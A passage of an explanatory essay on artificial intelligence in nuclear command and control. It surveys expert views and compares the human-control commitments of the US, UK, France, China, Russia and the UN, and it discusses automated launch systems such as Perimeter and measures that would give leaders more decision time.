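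People also make mistakes that machines might catch. Scharre told the CSIS audience that in 2007 the Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them across the country without noticing. He meant this as a reason not to trust the military with a difficult new technology, but it is just as good a reason for more automatic checks. He also said that AI which is right 80 or 90% of the time is nowhere near good enough for nuclear weapons. That is true of a system working alone, but a filter whose results people can check should be compared with the present system, which has had serious false alarms.

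Mineiro's argument about time is weaker than it looks. Most of the nine minutes it takes to confirm a launch are spent waiting for the missile to come into radar view, which faster software can't shorten. AI could save time mostly in the conference and the briefing, where it would summarise and interpret information for the president and where errors would be hardest to notice. Any time saved would help only if commanders gave it to the president instead of asking for a decision sooner.

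Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, argues instead for using AI to predict how an adversary would react to American strikes (*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*, 2026). In his invented example, the United States destroys a Chinese naval base with conventional weapons. The model gives a 68% chance of large conventional attacks on American bases in Guam and Japan, a 20% chance of no response, a 10% chance of a nuclear strike on the base in Guam and a 2% chance of one on Hawaii. Commanders would treat this as one input among several. Peters says it would be irresponsible not to use AI if it predicts such reactions better than people do.

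The conditional is fair, but it is very hard to establish because there are no past nuclear exchanges against which to check the predictions. A figure such as 2% looks like a measurement but could be little more than a guess. Human advisers have no such record either, though they are less likely to offer a percentage. The results of Payne's games are discouraging. His models often predicted each other well without a deadline, but under one they badly misjudged GPT-5.2 because they had learned to expect restraint from it. A model of China's leaders built on their peacetime behaviour could fail in the same way.

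Experts disagree about how much AI nuclear forces use now. Mineiro said that AI was already in NC3. Eight months later, in September 2025, Shanahan wrote that there was no evidence of any state intending to put AI directly into NC3. They differ partly over definitions, since Mineiro counted a wide range of signal processing and even the design of computer chips. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, say that nuclear uses are a lower priority at the Pentagon, apart from some work such as cybersecurity for NC3. Two months later, the Arms Control Association's *Addressing the Growing Threats Posed by AI in Nuclear Operations* (2026) said that the nuclear-armed states were integrating AI rapidly.

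Shanahan replies to the optimists that several small uses of AI, each reasonable in itself, can combine into a system nobody has tested. One model's error becomes the next model's input, and no simulation captures the whole system in a real crisis. He therefore wants studies of how the parts interact, including the conventional systems around NC3, and thinks the findings may justify banning some uses. This seems a better objection than Scharre's general one about unreliability, because it still applies when every component works well on its own.

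The psychologist Paul Slovic doubts human judgment as well as the machines. Scharre had said that an AI will never feel sick to its stomach about killing millions. But Slovic is known for his work on "psychic numbing", the finding that people's concern does not grow in proportion to the number of lives at stake, so a president may not feel the difference between one million deaths and ten million either. In *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, Slovic (2026) treats reducing the risk of use and abolishing the weapons as steps on one path. He can therefore recommend reducing the risk until the weapons are abolished, whereas Jacobsen offered no interim measure when Cowen pressed her.

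Lin, who has written with Slovic on nuclear decisions, is more willing to weigh AI's drawbacks against its benefits. One of Lin's five principles in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025) is to judge the risks of AI within a country's whole nuclear posture. The same warning software is much more dangerous in a country that plans to launch on warning than in one that is prepared to wait, because the country that waits will find out whether the alarm was real before firing.

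## What have governments promised about human control, and does it answer her concern?

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have promised in some form to keep people in control of their nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* collects statements from the United States, Russia, China, Britain, France, India and Pakistan, and lists none from Israel or North Korea. None of these promises is a treaty. Some cover only the decision to use a weapon, while others also cover the steps that inform it.

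### What each government has promised

The broadest national promise dates from August 2022, when the United States, Britain and France told a review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) that they would keep people involved in "all actions critical to informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The word "informing" matters because it extends the promise from the launch order back to the warning and advice that precede it. The three countries' paper does not mention AI, as Shanahan points out. That October, the Biden administration put nearly the same words into its Nuclear Posture Review, which promised a human in the loop.

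Britain had already made its own promise, in its June 2022 defence AI strategy, to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times, however it used AI in its strategic systems. France relies on the joint paper, which it cited again in its report to the 2026 NPT conference. These are all statements of policy, and a later government could drop them without changing any law.

The State Department later included the broad wording in a draft of its political declaration on military AI, but the published version does not mention nuclear weapons. The wording reappeared in the Blueprint for Action, a non-binding document from a 2024 summit in South Korea. The United States, Britain, France and Pakistan endorsed the document.

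When Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met on 16 November 2024, they made a narrower agreement to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", which leaves out the steps that inform the decision. Christopher Ford, a former American arms control official, writes that they were addressing the fear most people think of first, that leaders might let a machine decide whether to start a nuclear war (Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*).

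A month later Congress put a promise into law in section 1638 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025. The section makes it American policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of "positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" to use nuclear weapons. Under the same policy, AI should not undermine nuclear safeguards or alter the way crews check that a command is genuine (AGORA's *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, an entry in a database of AI laws). But the section is titled a "sense of Congress", and "should" is weaker than "shall". The advocacy group Encode, which helped to draft the section, says it allows AI in early warning and strategic communications (Encode's *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA*).

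The following year's act had nearly two dozen provisions on AI. Those the Institute for Law & AI considers most notable create a Pentagon steering committee on advanced AI and a common framework for assessing models. They concern the whole department rather than nuclear launch.

In its May 2026 report to the NPT conference, the Trump administration renewed the American promise to keep a human in the loop "for informing and executing the President's decisions" to start or stop using nuclear weapons. The new wording omits the earlier phrase "all actions critical to". The drafters may not have intended to change the policy, but the old wording required a person at every critical step, while the new wording might require only one person somewhere in the process.

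The commander of US Strategic Command said in March 2026 that AI and machine learning "are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", where they help to interpret large streams of data. Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, quoted the remark in a speech that July (Kimball (2026), in *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). A year earlier the previous commander, Anthony Cotton, had told the Senate that AI would "remain subordinate to the authority and accountability vested in humans". The two statements are compatible, because AI can help to analyse data while remaining under human authority.

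Russia told the 2026 NPT conference that "human involvement and judgment play a decisive role" in its nuclear forces, under strict oversight by its highest leaders. It has not adopted the American, British and French wording about informing decisions, and it opposes putting "meaningful human control" into international agreements because international law does not define the term. In a November 2025 white paper, China went a little further than the Biden–Xi statement by calling for "all relevant weapons systems" to be under human control, but that sentence does not mention nuclear weapons, warning or advice. India said in February 2026 that nuclear decisions would stay under human control. Pakistan supports the principle and has urged every nuclear-armed state to endorse it.

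### The United Nations vote

On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence*, its first resolution on AI in nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). It demands human control and oversight of the whole NC3 system until nuclear weapons are eliminated. It also urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies under which these systems "will not autonomously initiate decisions" on nuclear use, and to tell other countries how they carry out those policies. The resolution is not legally binding.

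The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025). RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that every nuclear-armed state either opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained.

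France and Britain thus voted against a text that quotes their own policy. Their opposition did not necessarily mean they supported automated launch, because the resolution also calls the elimination of nuclear weapons the only absolute guarantee against their use, which nuclear-armed governments seldom accept. The American delegation said it opposed a companion resolution on military AI in general because it feared "a global governance regime designed to institute centralized control over a critical technology", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*.

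### What the wording allows

Read literally, the commitments have these effects at the points where AI could enter NC3:

| Commitment | Sensing and fusing data | Advising and planning | Sending orders | Authorising launch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint NPT paper and US posture review, 2022 | A person at each critical step | A person at each critical step | A person at each critical step | A person decides |
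| British AI strategy, 2022 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | Political leaders keep control |
| Biden–Xi statement, 2024 | Not addressed | Not addressed | Not addressed | A person decides |
| Section 1638, 2024 | AI allowed if safeguards stay intact | AI allowed if safeguards stay intact | Checks on orders stay intact and people carry them out | The president decides |
| UN resolution, 2025 | Human control and oversight | Human control and oversight | Human control and oversight | No machine starts the decision |
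| US report to the NPT, 2026 | A person somewhere in the process | A person somewhere in the process | A person takes part | The president decides |

None of the six promises bars AI from warning or advice. The broad ones add a person but leave the software in place. Agahi describes two American projects that all six would allow. In 2024, Northrop Grumman was working on machine-learning software that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to discard false missile tracks. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss.

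The role of a human in the loop at these earlier stages is also unclear. The Pentagon's 2012 definition requires an operator to select and authorise specific targets, which suits a weapon but not a summary of radar data. An officer who reads a machine's summary and forwards it might count as a human in the loop. The nuclear-armed states have not agreed on a definition, and the Arms Control Association knows of no active talks among the major ones on how to put the principle into practice.

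### Does this answer Jacobsen's concern?

Jacobsen worries about a leader who has about six minutes to decide and may be wrong about what is happening. A promise that a person will make the decision does not give that leader more time, because the time available depends on missile flight times and launch procedure.

AI could shorten the time leaders have to decide even if a government did exactly what it promised about human control. At a meeting of more than 60 specialists in February 2026, one panellist argued that delay can calm a crisis, because diplomacy through human channels makes governments move more slowly and with more restraint. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), which reports the discussion, contrasts this with the Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy of adopting the technology quickly. Kimball adds that speed could weaken human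 oversight of war plans as well as of decisions. If software helped write the strike options, a president could choose freely among them and still be relying on judgments that no person had properly examined.

The promises also do not guarantee sound information. The Biden–Xi statement does not address it. The broader wording at least puts a person between the software and the president, but people also handled the false report about the Chinese ship, and the first of them passed it on. The General Assembly came closest to Jacobsen's worry in the preamble to its resolution, which mentions shorter response times, automation bias and misleading output, but its remedy is still human control and oversight. Shanahan's disclosure rule would do more, because leaders would at least know when to question a report.

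Verifying such promises is harder still, because satellites that can count missile silos can't show what software a warning centre runs. A government would have to open its most secret systems to a rival, and a software update a week later could make the inspection worthless. Inspectors would also struggle to tell whether an officer weighs each recommendation or simply approves them all. By 2026 it was unclear whether the United States and China had taken any steps in line with their 2024 statement, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Risk Reduction*.

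Defenders of the narrow promise can accept all of this. Shanahan calls the Biden–Xi agreement "an important beginning", and he considers automated launch authority among the gravest risks but also relatively easy to prohibit. The diplomatic record supports him, since Biden and Xi could agree on one sentence about the decision itself, whereas no nuclear-armed state voted for the General Assembly's much wider text. The narrow promise also rules out the most dangerous use of AI in NC3.

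A promise of human control is worth having, provided governments don't stop there. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) calls for agreements that turn the principle into working safeguards. Proposals from the specialists' meeting include a special testing regime for AI in nuclear systems, a way of reporting incidents, and a preference for low-risk uses such as maintenance. Testing would help a president with six minutes to decide more than another declaration would, because it could catch a faulty model before a crisis.

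### Why a government might automate anyway

A government might also have a reason to break the narrow promise. Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz argue in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026) that automation could make nuclear threats more believable. Threats against another nuclear-armed state normally lack credibility because carrying them out would invite a devastating reply and break a strong norm against using nuclear weapons. If a machine will fire once an enemy crosses a line, the enemy can no longer count on the leader to have second thoughts.

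They tested this on British members of parliament and the public. In their scenario, Russia invaded Estonia and threatened NATO countries, including Britain, with a nuclear attack if they came to Estonia's aid. When Russia had automated the threat, respondents found it more credible and were more willing to back down.

The experiment shows how people react to a description of an automated threat. A real government would first have to be convinced that the system existed and that the Russian president had not kept a way to switch it off. It would also consult allies and intelligence agencies, which survey respondents could not do. The finding still matters because expecting this reaction would be enough to tempt Russia to make an automated threat. Schwartz and Horowitz call such systems incredibly dangerous and present their results as a warning.

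The trigger would be a serious weakness. A sensor can detect a nuclear explosion fairly reliably, but a machine enforcing the threat over Estonia would have to decide whether a convoy or a flight of aircraft counted as NATO intervention. If it was wrong, nobody would be there to doubt it, as Petrov doubted the warning he received.

In the 1980s the Soviet Union built something close to this, a system called Perimeter, or Dead Hand, that monitored Soviet territory for signs of a nuclear attack. If it could not reach the leadership, it automatically passed launch authority to a lower-ranking officer on duty, who could order retaliation. Schwartz and Horowitz call it fundamentally defensive because it was meant to guarantee retaliation even if the leaders were dead. The American analysts Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin have argued that the United States needs its own dead hand.

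Perimeter shows how little some of the promises would exclude. It would arguably have satisfied the Biden–Xi wording, because a person still made the final decision, even though a machine determined who that person was. It would be harder to reconcile with Section 1638, which refers to decisions by the president.

Perimeter may also have given Soviet leaders more time. Valery Yarynich, an officer who worked on it, later said it was meant to restrain leaders who might otherwise launch on a doubtful warning, because they would know their forces would retaliate even if they waited and were killed. This is the best argument for such a system, and it addresses Jacobsen's complaint about haste more directly than any promise of human control does. But submarines at sea can provide much the same assurance without having a machine transfer the authority to launch.

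The Soviet government kept Perimeter secret, and a promise not to build another system like it would be very hard to check. But a government that automated a threat to frighten others would have to tell them about it, so that violation would at least be visible.

### Measures that would give leaders more time

Cutting arsenals is the only measure aimed at time and information that Jacobsen has clearly argued for. She calls sole authority insane and regards launch on warning as dangerous, so she would probably welcome limits on both, but that is an inference from her criticism.

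Ending launch on warning would help most. William Perry, the former defence secretary whom Jacobsen quotes, proposed it with Tom Collina in their 2020 book *The Button*. A president who had ruled out firing before the warheads landed would not have to act within six minutes, and a false alarm would become clear when nothing exploded. A real attack could then destroy the silo missiles, but American submarines carry more than half of the country's deployed warheads. A rival could not verify the change of policy, but it could verify the removal of the silo missiles, which Perry and Collina also favour.

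Officials said in August 2026 that the revised guidance from Colby's nuclear strategy review would emphasise tactical weapons and limited strikes, according to the Arms Control Association (2026). Giving less weight to damage limitation might ease the pressure on presidents to fire quickly, but more options would give them more to read in the same few minutes.

Limits on the president's sole authority would help less in a false alarm than their supporters might expect. The best-known bill, from Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu, would require Congress to declare war before the president could use nuclear weapons first. It makes an exception when the president has determined that an enemy has already launched a nuclear strike, which is what a president misled by a false alarm would believe. Requiring a second official to agree would cover that case, but it would take up some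 of the available time, and both people might be looking at the same faulty summary.

Sharing warning data would instead improve the information. Around New Year 2000, when both countries feared computer failures, Russian officers joined Americans in Colorado to watch American warning data. In June 2000, Bill Clinton and Vladimir Putin agreed to set up a permanent joint centre in Moscow, but it never opened. A second country's sensors would be valuable because they would not share the faults of one's own software, although a hostile government could falsify the data.

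Announcing missile tests in advance is a more modest version of the same idea. Russia still supports both this practice and nuclear crisis communication. China reportedly gave the United States little notice before testing a submarine-launched missile on 6 July 2026.

The arms cuts Jacobsen wants have become harder to arrange. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired in February 2026. In May Donald Trump said Xi Jinping had responded very positively to his proposal for a cap on American, Russian and Chinese warheads, according to the Associated Press' *Trump raised a potential nuclear deal between the U.S., Russia and China* (2026). China has more than 600 warheads, while America and Russia have more than 5,000 each, so an equal cap would either let China build many more or require very deep cuts from the other two.

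The Arms Control Association suggests that the five nuclear powers in the Non-Proliferation Treaty freeze their long-range launchers at current numbers and negotiate a binding declaration on human control. The United States and Russia each have fewer than 800 launchers, China has about 550, and Britain and France have about 96 between them. Other countries could verify the freeze largely with their own satellites, but they could not verify the declaration that way. A freeze would also leave every existing missile in place and give a president no more time to decide than before.
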